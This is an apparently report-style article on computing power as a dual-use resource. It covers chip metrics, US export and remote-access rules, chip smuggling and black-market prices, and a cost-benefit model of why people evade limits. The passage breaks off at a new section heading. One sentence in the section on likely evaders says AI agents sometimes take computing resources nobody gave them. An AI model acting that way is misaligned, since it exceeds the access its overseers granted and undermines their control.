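# Dual-use computing power and the evasion of compute limits

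## What computing power is and how it is limited

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computers to carry out arithmetic. It is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. The same machine can help design a medicine and help plan a cyberattack. Governments have begun to limit compute, largely because the most capable AI systems need so much of it. A compute limit is any rule that caps, licenses, denies or attaches duties to computing power. Evasion means getting around such a rule, either by breaking it or by following its wording while defeating its purpose.

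### Chips, clusters and rented machines

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Modern AI chips developed from video game graphics chips. Graphics and AI models both require enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which ordinary processors handle poorly. Nvidia, now the leading designer of AI chips, began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips for PC games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and the company then turned towards AI. Its H100 chip is a common reference point, and analysts often count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

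To train a leading model, developers wire thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine. They house it in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

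Most AI developers rent such machines over a network from a cloud provider. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market. This arrangement, called remote access, means that a chip and its user can be in different places, so a rule about the location of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Training a model and running it

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the developer's computers process a large amount of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Developers usually then tune the model further, which takes much less compute. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing its answer to an input.

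Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, but a popular model answers millions of people, so most AI compute goes to running models, which is called inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of its workload, and a Google figure that it accounted for 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. They also note that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, which makes small-scale use hard for outsiders to detect.

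The distinction between training and running a model matters for limits because existing thresholds count only training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from the running stage, because a model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can do more than its training compute would suggest. This sometimes takes resources comparable to those of a small training run. If so, training compute is a weaker guide to a model's capability than it was when legislators first wrote it into law.

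### FLOP and TPP

Rules on compute use two main units, FLOP and FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The two units are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are so similar.

An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, one chip would take about 320 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the European Union's AI Act begins to impose extra duties. A cluster of 20,000 would take just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

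TPP, or total processing performance, measures the capacity of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their datasheets. In practice, one multiplies the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers used.

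Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping part of the arithmetic that Nvidia says doubles standard performance. TPP is calculated without sparsity, so the correct input is half the listed figure, about 989. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800.

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score of about 15,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

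Officials can check a limit on TPP before a chip leaves the factory, because they can calculate TPP from the chip's published specifications. A limit on total FLOP applies to a computing job rather than a chip. Checking it requires knowing which chips the job used, for how long and how intensively, and in most cases only the developer and its cloud provider know this.

### Why governments reach for compute

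Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. Developers kept paying for more compute because it kept producing better models. The researchers also identify four properties of compute that make it governable.

Compute is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable in the ways just described. Its supply chain is also concentrated, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that this is still true. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and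 only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Of the ingredients of AI, Sastry and colleagues rated only compute high on all four properties. They gave finished models one high rating, for concentrated supply, and gave data, algorithms and human talent none. Data, algorithms and models are information, so access to them is hard to restrict because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

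Sastry and colleagues expect governments to police harmful uses of AI, as they do with most products, but think this insufficient for the most severe risks. Thieves can steal a model's weights and run copies on modest hardware that no regulator will find. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model runs, as when a model helps someone design a pathogen. Controls on training apply before either problem arises. The argument for them seems sound for models that only a few well-funded developers can build, but much weaker once many people can build them.

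It is less clear how far the four properties hold in practice. Detectability looks like the most fragile. Epoch AI, a research group, searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large AI data centres and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government with inspectors should do better, since the search covered only large sites visible in public sources. But finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the physical detectability of frontier training could erode within a decade if developers learn to spread training across many ordinary sites.

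The other worry is that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that this matters less if the concern is whichever models are most capable at the time, since those should continue to need the most compute. But compute limits become less effective every year at controlling a fixed capability, such as help with a particular weapon. They also concede that compute limits are poorly suited to small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, and a rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

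Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several co-authors of the full report worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy".

### The four kinds of limit

In late 2026 three kinds of compute limit exist in law, and a fourth is only a proposal.

- **Thresholds that trigger duties.** A developer whose training run passes a set number of FLOP must meet extra obligations, but may go ahead. The EU's threshold is in force; Ansari lists the American one, a reporting duty in a 2023 executive order, as revoked, and the British approach as non-statutory.
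- **Export licences.** A seller needs government permission to send chips above a certain performance to certain countries. The United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for China since 2022, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions.
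- **Conditions on renting.** These govern who may use chips in someone else's data centre. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre when the supplier knows it will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
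- **Outright caps.** A cap would forbid training above a certain size altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring of runs in a band below that.

The proposed ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties, so it would prohibit some training to which those duties don't currently apply. A single rule can also combine different kinds of limit. An applicant for one of the January 2026 export licences must certify that the Chinese buyer will screen its own remote users, so the export licence also sets a condition on renting out computing power.

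### Breaking a limit and defeating its purpose

Some evasion is simply illegal, most obviously smuggling. ABC News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggling, among other subjects, at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. In such cases the rule may be well drafted, and the task is to detect and punish violations.

Other evasion complies with the text of the rule. Suppose a rule forbids shipping a chip to China, and a Chinese company rents the same chip in a data centre in a third country. The company gets the computing power without the chip entering China. BIS (2026) said it designed its November rule to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Training thresholds have a similar weakness, since a developer can stay below one and still reach frontier capability, as Ansari notes. More inspectors would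 not help in such cases because there is no violation to find, so the rule itself has to change.

Not every developer below a threshold is evading it. Some may train a small model because that is all they need, and this can look identical to evasion from outside. It is also not always clear whether a workaround is legal. The November rule includes statements about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. BIS may regard these earlier arrangements as breaches even if the operators thought they were lawful.

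## Sorting uses of computing power from beneficial to harmful

Most computing is harmless or useful, so a compute limit has to leave most of it alone. The uses it should restrict are hard to pick out because nearly all uses run on the same kinds of machine, and because a use can be dangerous even when nobody involved means any harm.

How uses are sorted also depends on the definition of "dual use". The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, applies the term to items with both civilian and military purposes. A US policy on pathogen research applies it more widely, to research that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. Research at a careless civilian laboratory could fall under the US definition but not under Wassenaar's.

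### The range of uses

Almost nobody wants to restrict the use of computing power to simulate the atmosphere for weather forecasts or to search for molecules that might treat a disease. Commercial uses are slightly more controversial. Online shops and social media companies run recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will want to buy or watch. Critics doubt that the systems do their users much good, but few people consider them a security threat, and the US rule of November 2026 exempts them.

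Uses of computing power in policing, surveillance and military planning are contested, and no ranking of them will be neutral. Police can use face recognition to find a missing child or to identify people at a peaceful protest. Whether such a use is acceptable depends on who does it, to whom and under what legal authority, and reasonable people disagree about particular cases. Governments also tend to allow their own armed forces uses that they would deny to a rival's.

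Reckless uses are dangerous but not malicious. The main example is training a very capable model without testing it for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft. The Centre for Future Generations points out that no global rule requires safety tests, and that developers might run them haphazardly to be first to market.

Finally, some uses are plainly criminal, either because of their purpose, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack, or because of how the user got the computing power. Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing, according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, which was profitable only because he didn't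 pay for the computing.

Thieves also steal access to AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant, Google's security business, responded to several such incidents in 2026, some with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Google expects criminals to prefer stealing model access to stealing computing power for cryptocurrency. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, describes an underground service that resells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google's researchers linked the service to someone who ran up nearly $1 million in charges on one victim's account.

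Whether computing power was stolen is a poor guide to how dangerous its use is. Some customers of the $60 service presumably have criminal plans, but others may just want a cheap chatbot. A customer with a valid contract can do far more damage than Parks did.

### The same machines at both ends

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024. Scientists use many supercomputers for climate research or biomedical engineering, but El Capitan's main job is nuclear weapons science, according to ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists its tasks as maintaining the ageing US stockpile, developing two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, and running AI projects such as discovering new materials. The laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) describes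 a smaller sibling, Tuolumne, as a machine for open science. The laboratory also uses computers to design medical treatments against biological threats. An inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell which of these jobs it did.

It is debatable whether El Capitan's weapons work belongs at the harmful end. US officials argue that simulation lets them maintain the nuclear stockpile without resuming explosive tests.

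The software is often the same as well. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes a demonstration in which researchers made a drug-design model search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

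Nobody made any of the molecules, though, and turning a list of predicted poisons into a weapon would take much more work. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal says that producing and safely handling such chemicals takes sophisticated expertise and materials. This is difficult even for known chemicals, and more so for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. The demonstration is good evidence that a drug-design tool is easy to redirect towards designing poisons, but much weaker evidence that amateurs could use it to kill people.

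According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that helps design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at attaching to the cells it infects.

Ordinary office software also has both beneficial and harmful uses. Many businesses use cloud services to transcribe meetings and translate documents. Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* summarises an Associated Press investigation, which found that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, which it transcribed and translated. The military then cross-checked the resulting intelligence against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

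### Malicious and misguided users

A malicious user wants to cause harm, or knows that harm is likely and goes ahead for gain. A misguided user means well but misjudges the risk. For example, a developer might believe that a new model is safe and release it without proper tests, or a biologist might train a model on virus data to speed up work on vaccines and give little thought to what else the model could do.

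A background check designed to find smugglers or terrorists would not flag misguided users, because they have no bad intent. They give their real names, describe their projects honestly and pay their bills. They have no criminal record and no reason to hide behind a shell company.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* mentions that scientists have used AI models to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This raised concerns that similar methods might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. The scientists may have judged that risk well, but their good intentions don't show whether they did.

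Misguided and malicious users require different remedies. A misguided user may stop or change course once somebody explains the danger, so a compulsory review before the work begins could do a lot of good. A malicious user would lie to the reviewers, but refusing access works if someone can identify that user. Refusal is unnecessarily harsh on a laboratory that only needs better precautions.

The line between them is sometimes blurred. A company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to believe its model is safe, and may avoid checking carefully. Very few criminals could pay for a frontier training run, so the private actors most likely to cause a disaster with one are probably respectable firms that have made a mistake.

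### Testing who the user is

A rule can sort uses of computing power by the user's identity, the purpose of the computing, the amount of it, or the safeguards around it. Identity is the easiest to write into law because officials can publish a list. The US Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The November 2026 rule is based instead on where a company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered.

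This approach works reasonably well on large institutions with a public history, as long as the seller is willing to comply. Recent Chinese procurement records suggest that it works much less well when buyers go through resellers.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001 and since 2019 has had a policy of refusing most licences for exports to it. Even so, in October 2026 the university chose a little-known Chinese company to supply its management school with two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) cites a notice of the purchase on the university's website.

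The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing from Chinese suppliers. Two of them gave its cybersecurity school seven months' use of servers with eight H200s each, for training and adjusting AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, while the management school's chips cost 437,350 yuan apiece, so the university could rent eight chips for seven months for roughly the price of buying one. A rule that covered only sales would not apply to this cheaper option.

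Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through domestic suppliers. Several of the institutions had close links to the defence industry or military research. CNN separately reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the preceding few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

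The records show that a blacklisted university could openly advertise for restricted chips and find companies offering to supply them. However, EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the October notice does not confirm that the supplier delivered the chips, reveal where they came from or establish that anyone broke US export law. Chinese law does require procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they sign, which makes delivery more likely. The quantities are also small, as two chips, or even a few servers, are nowhere near enough to train a leading model.

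An identity test also fails when the user pretends to be someone else. Parks opened numerous accounts under different names and companies. Stolen accounts make the problem worse, because the provider sees the name of a real customer who has already passed its checks. The test is also useless against misguided users, whose identities are not in question.

It also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, such as students and staff at a listed university who work on harmless subjects. The management school may have wanted its chips to forecast demand, or it may have been buying them for colleagues who work on missiles, and an American official has no easy way to find out which. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters is broader still, since it applies whatever the company does.

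### Testing what the use is

Most people care mainly about what computing power is used for, so purpose seems the natural thing to test. A purpose test can allow a weapons laboratory to forecast the weather and stop a respectable company from spying on people, but the purpose is hard to determine.

The simplest method is to ask customers what they are using the computing power for, though they can lie. When one provider asked about the account, Parks claimed to be building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

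Even an honest answer about what computing power will be used for may not show whether the use is harmful. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University bought computing services for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use these simulations to work out how air flows around an object and whether the object will hold together, which is equally relevant to an airliner and a missile.

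Providers can also try to infer a job's purpose from outside signals, which is called workload classification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that classifiers can distinguish AI training from other computing when users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. Even when a provider recognises that a job is AI training, it cannot tell from that whether the model is meant for vaccines or weapons.

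Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military unit shows how a purpose test works in practice. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls it had gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid such surveillance, and the company opened a review. Seven weeks later, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off certain services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

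Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had not looked at the customer's data at any point because of its privacy commitments. Its investigators instead examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. These contained information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking those commitments.

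So Microsoft did enforce a rule about purpose, but only after journalists had told it where to look, and most customers will never attract that kind of attention. A customer that loses access might also easily go elsewhere. In *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), sources said that the unit, known as Unit 8200, planned to move its data to another cloud provider, in which case the surveillance would have continued without Microsoft.

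Others thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) sets out a demand, made jointly with Amnesty International and other groups, that the company suspend all business contributing to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Microsoft had kept its cybersecurity work for Israel because it considered the objectionable use separable from the rest of the relationship. Whether that is right depends on facts about the customer's operations that outsiders, and perhaps Microsoft itself, do not have.

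A purpose test wrongly burdens people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Security researchers look for the same software flaws as criminal hackers, but in order to fix them. Toxicologists need to predict which molecules are poisonous. If providers had to read customers' data to tell legitimate work from misuse, every customer would lose some privacy.

### Testing how much computing power

The amount of computing power is easier to measure than its purpose, and measuring it does not depend on anyone's honesty about their intentions. It is therefore the most useful test for finding misguided developers of very large models, because a company that trains such a model exceeds the threshold whatever its motives.

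Compute thresholds can miss harmful work that uses little computing power. The search for toxic molecules, for example, took less than six hours. Some governments and researchers have therefore considered lower thresholds for biological models.

The rentals at Northwestern Polytechnical illustrate the scale. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so eight of them running continuously at peak speed for seven months would perform about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2, but about a seventieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for extra duties. A rule based only on the size of training runs would not cover the contract.

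The amount of computing power a customer uses may also fail to reveal misuse of finished models. Using AI to search software for weaknesses might take enough computing for the cloud provider to notice, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether such misuse takes an exceptional amount, or will continue to. Many legitimate customers also run models heavily.

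Compute limits wrongly burden people with large but harmless projects. Climate scientists and recommendation companies, for example, can use enormous amounts of computing power. Heim and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale AI work and all non-AI computing. The non-AI exemption would help climate scientists, but it would also cover some weapons simulations.

A threshold set too low would also cover academics. The Centre for Future Generations says several US universities have announced clusters of 100 to 300 H100s, and thinks treating every chip as dual-use may be an overreaction. Even with 300 chips running at full speed, a university would need about thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rule aimed at frontier models can safely exempt most such clusters.

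### Testing what safeguards are in place

A rule can also depend on what precautions the user has taken, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft, and preventing unauthorised people from logging in to the chips. The US export rule of January 2026 partly takes this approach. According to EconoTimes, its conditions include security certifications and third-party testing.

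This is the best test for recklessness. It also has the advantage that a developer who fails it can improve their security, whereas a university cannot easily get itself off a blacklist.

The rule's main weakness is that people with bad purposes can take good precautions. A secret weapons laboratory may have excellent security, and a dishonest user can produce the right documents and ignore them. Even honest developers lack very reliable tests. The Centre for Future Generations warns that safety tests can miss abilities that emerge after testing, and that evaluators have no internationally accepted standards. A developer could therefore follow the rule fully and still release something dangerous.

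The cost falls hardest on small developers and universities. A large company can hire outside testers and security staff, while a small laboratory may have to abandon a harmless project because it cannot afford to prove it is harmless. Combining the safeguards test with a size threshold would avoid much of this burden.

Governments already combine tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the November rule, explains it by citing harmful uses such as developing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the licence requirement depends on where customers are headquartered and how much computing they receive. Officials can check those facts and use them as a stand-in for purposes they cannot observe.

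A rule that applies only to users who meet all of several conditions will affect fewer innocent people, but it will also be easier to evade, because a user only has to avoid one of the conditions. Applying the rule to anyone who meets at least one of them has the opposite effects.

### Whether to regulate computing power, models or conduct

Given these problems, some people would rather regulate what users do with computing power. Making chemical weapons is already illegal, and the international body that enforces the ban is responsible for preventing their spread whether or not AI is involved. Under such a law, nobody has to decide which chips are dangerous, and innocent users are left alone. Heim and colleagues, who generally favour governing compute, accept much of this argument. They call compute controls a blunt tool that acts upstream of both the risks and the benefits, and think penalties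 after the fact are probably appropriate for many misuses of AI.

Kosal's point about chemistry also supports this view. Someone with a computer-generated list of poisons still has to obtain materials and equipment, which authorities can watch for. If the hard part of causing harm comes after the computing, it may be better to control those later steps.

Another option is to regulate the models themselves. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for weighing a biological model's risks and benefits before anyone develops it. Reviewers could then distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size, which no compute threshold can do. But they would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, and a general-purpose model may have abilities that its developers have not found. Existing export controls on software do not help much either. The Centre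 for Future Generations notes that both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation exclude software that is generally available to the public, which seems to exempt any model its developer has released for public download.

The best argument for controlling compute is still that it acts before harm occurs. Heim and colleagues think this is justified where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. Punishment is also a weak deterrent for misguided users, who do not believe they are doing anything punishable.

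Compute seems a sensible basis for sorting uses by scale but a poor one for sorting them by purpose. Governments could use it to identify a few very large projects and require safeguards of them. Laws on surveillance, fraud and weapons could deal with smaller projects, whichever chips the offenders used. This division works less well between rival states. An American judge could send Parks to prison for a year and a day but has no comparable power over a weapons laboratory in China. American officials who want to slow such a laboratory have few options other than withholding chips, which also keeps them from the management school.

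## Working out who would evade a limit, and why

Anyone who designs a compute limit has to guess who will try to evade it. Likely evaders differ in what they want, how much they can spend, how long they can wait and what would stop them. For example, a fine that would ruin a small trader would matter little to a large company and would not stop an army.

### Likely evaders

Brokers want profit, so they buy chips where the sale is legal and resell them where it isn't. Their budget is whatever they or their customers can put up for stock, and they want that money back quickly. Most probably don't care what the chips are for. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes a Shenzhen vendor who says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Brokers are the easiest group to deter, because they can switch to other goods once the margin no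 longer justifies the risk. Salespeople at reputable manufacturers can behave like brokers if they close a sale without asking who the customer really is.

Firms racing to keep up with their competitors can spend far more than a broker, but they can't wait long. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that President Trump has said the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once a newer generation is out. That would do little to help a developer whose rivals are training on Blackwell chips now.

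China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes two allegations against Chinese developers. A White House adviser said that Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, and the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips smuggled into China in pieces. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it far-fetched.

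A large firm has a lot to lose, including suppliers and foreign customers, so the threat of being cut off should deter it somewhat. A legal alternative may work better. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, which reduces their need to smuggle. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long warned that export controls encourage the growth of Chinese competitors, so the government that set the limit may not welcome this.

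States seek military or economic strength. They can afford almost any markup on a few thousand chips, and a weapons programme can run for decades. Threats of punishment rarely deter them, but a limit can delay them and make them pay more.

Criminals want money, or tools for other crimes. Their budgets are often small, and some steal computing power instead of paying for it, as the cryptocurrency influencer Charles Parks did. They tend to be impatient and to pick the easiest victim, so a provider that checks identities and demands payment early may only drive them to another provider. The threat of prison deters some of them, provided they live where the authorities would arrest them.

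Some people evade a rule because they think it is wrong. A scientist may believe that research should be open to everyone, or a trader may see no reason to obey a foreign government. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), based on interviews with middlemen, users and repair shops in Asia, points out that the trade Americans call a black market is an ordinary market in China. Objectors usually have modest budgets, but conviction can make them patient. Punishment may confirm their belief that the rule is wrong, but explaining the rule clearly, keeping its scope narrow and offering a quick way to apply for an exemption might win some of them over.

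AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes take computing resources that nobody gave them. Strict access permissions are a better defence against this than any threat of punishment.

A single scheme often involves several of these groups. A state laboratory might use a friendly trading company, which deals with a salesperson trying to meet a sales target. The salesperson then hires a haulage firm that asks no questions. Each participant has different reasons for taking part and faces different risks.

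### When evasion pays

For evaders who care about money, a simple calculation gives a rough idea of whether a limit will deter them. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the evasion, L the loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. The evader gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so evasion pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which rearranges to

p < G / (G + L)

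Suppose a broker would gain $5 million by evading a limit but lose $20 million if caught. Evasion is profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. Doubling the loss to $40 million would lower that threshold to about 11%.

The formula assumes that a detected evader forfeits the gain. That is reasonable for a broker whose goods customs officers seize at the border, but less reasonable for a developer who has already trained a model on smuggled chips. If the evader keeps the gain either way, evasion is worthwhile whenever p is below G / L, which is 25% in the same example. If G is larger than L, evasion is worthwhile even when detection is certain.

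L is also limited to what the authorities can actually take, which may be much less than the maximum fine in the statute. A shell company with no assets has almost nothing to lose, although its owners may fear prison. People also have to guess p. A broker whose first three shipments arrive safely may conclude that nobody is looking, even though the chance of being caught at least once rises with each shipment. If each shipment carries an independent 5% risk, that chance is about 64% over twenty shipments.

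### Black-market prices

A limit that works makes chips scarce where it applies, which raises their price and makes smuggling more profitable. Recent prices in China show how large this effect can be.

The United States bars exports to China of Nvidia's B300, one of the company's most advanced chips. Chinese traders told the *Financial Times* that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled from 4 million yuan (about $560,000) in the six months to June 2026 (TechNews, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). By 9 November the price had reached $2.8 million (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). On 26 November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. A week later, 方 cited a *South China Morning Post* figure of $3 million.

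Ferreira's figures imply a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. If US prices were similar at the end of 2025, the premium was small or non-existent then, and nearly all of it appeared within a year. At the top price, two servers would bring a broker more than the $5 million in the example above, before transport costs and payments to other middlemen.

Suppose a broker plans to move ten servers and would lose $20 million if caught. With a margin of $100,000 a server, G is $1 million and evasion stops being profitable once the risk of detection reaches about 5%. With a margin of $2.7 million a server, G is $27 million and the break-even risk rises to 57%. Detection would therefore have to be about twelve times as likely for the same penalty to make evasion unprofitable.

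Enforcement can push prices up. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price to as much as $82,000 in June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. The November 2026 rule on remote access had a similar effect. 方 reports that B300 rental prices inside China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, as customers who could not buy servers rented them instead.

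Outside China, the same rule seems to have pushed prices down. Sellers began offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, and the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI equipment, told CNBC that the rule was the direct cause, according to Stan. In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, which 方 attributes to ample supply. Smugglers profit from the price difference between the two markets, which widened in November as prices rose in China and fell outside it.

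Enforcement is not necessarily self-defeating, because a higher price also means that fewer customers can afford the chips, and a laboratory that pays five times as much gets a fifth as many for its money. A large premium is fairly good evidence that the limit is restricting supply, but much weaker evidence of how many chips still get through. The reported prices are also mostly asking prices, and the reports disagree about availability. Ferreira found that buyers in Shenzhen could get restricted chips by asking the right person, while resellers there told the *South China Morning Post* that B300 servers had long since sold out and that buyers were settling for older models.

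### Why the calculation fails for states

A government that wants computers for its weapons laboratories is not seeking a profit, so G has no obvious monetary value. L is hard to raise because foreign courts cannot impose fines or prison terms on an intelligence service or a ministry. The state also has little reason to fear detection, since it tends to keep the machines even after they are discovered. It may even protect its suppliers by declining to treat their trade as a crime.

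States usually need help from people who can be fined or arrested, and the calculation applies better to those people. A broker can expect to gain only if the payment exceeds pL / (1 − p), where p is the chance of detection and L is the broker's loss if caught. If L is $20 million, the broker needs at least $20 million when p is 50%, $80 million when it is 80%, and $380 million when it is 95%. A rich state might pay $380 million for something it badly wanted, but not for routine supplies. Some brokers would refuse any payment because they don't want to go to prison.

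A limit aimed at a state should probably be judged by how much delay and expense it causes. How much the delay matters depends on what else the state has. In a study finished in June 1998, the US Department of Energy concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it already had so much testing experience. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers, so a limit on supercomputers would not have slowed it.

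### How the supercomputer limits were set

The United States had been limiting exports of powerful computers for decades before AI chips became a concern, and much of what happened is on record. The best starting point is *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned to help them set a new limit.

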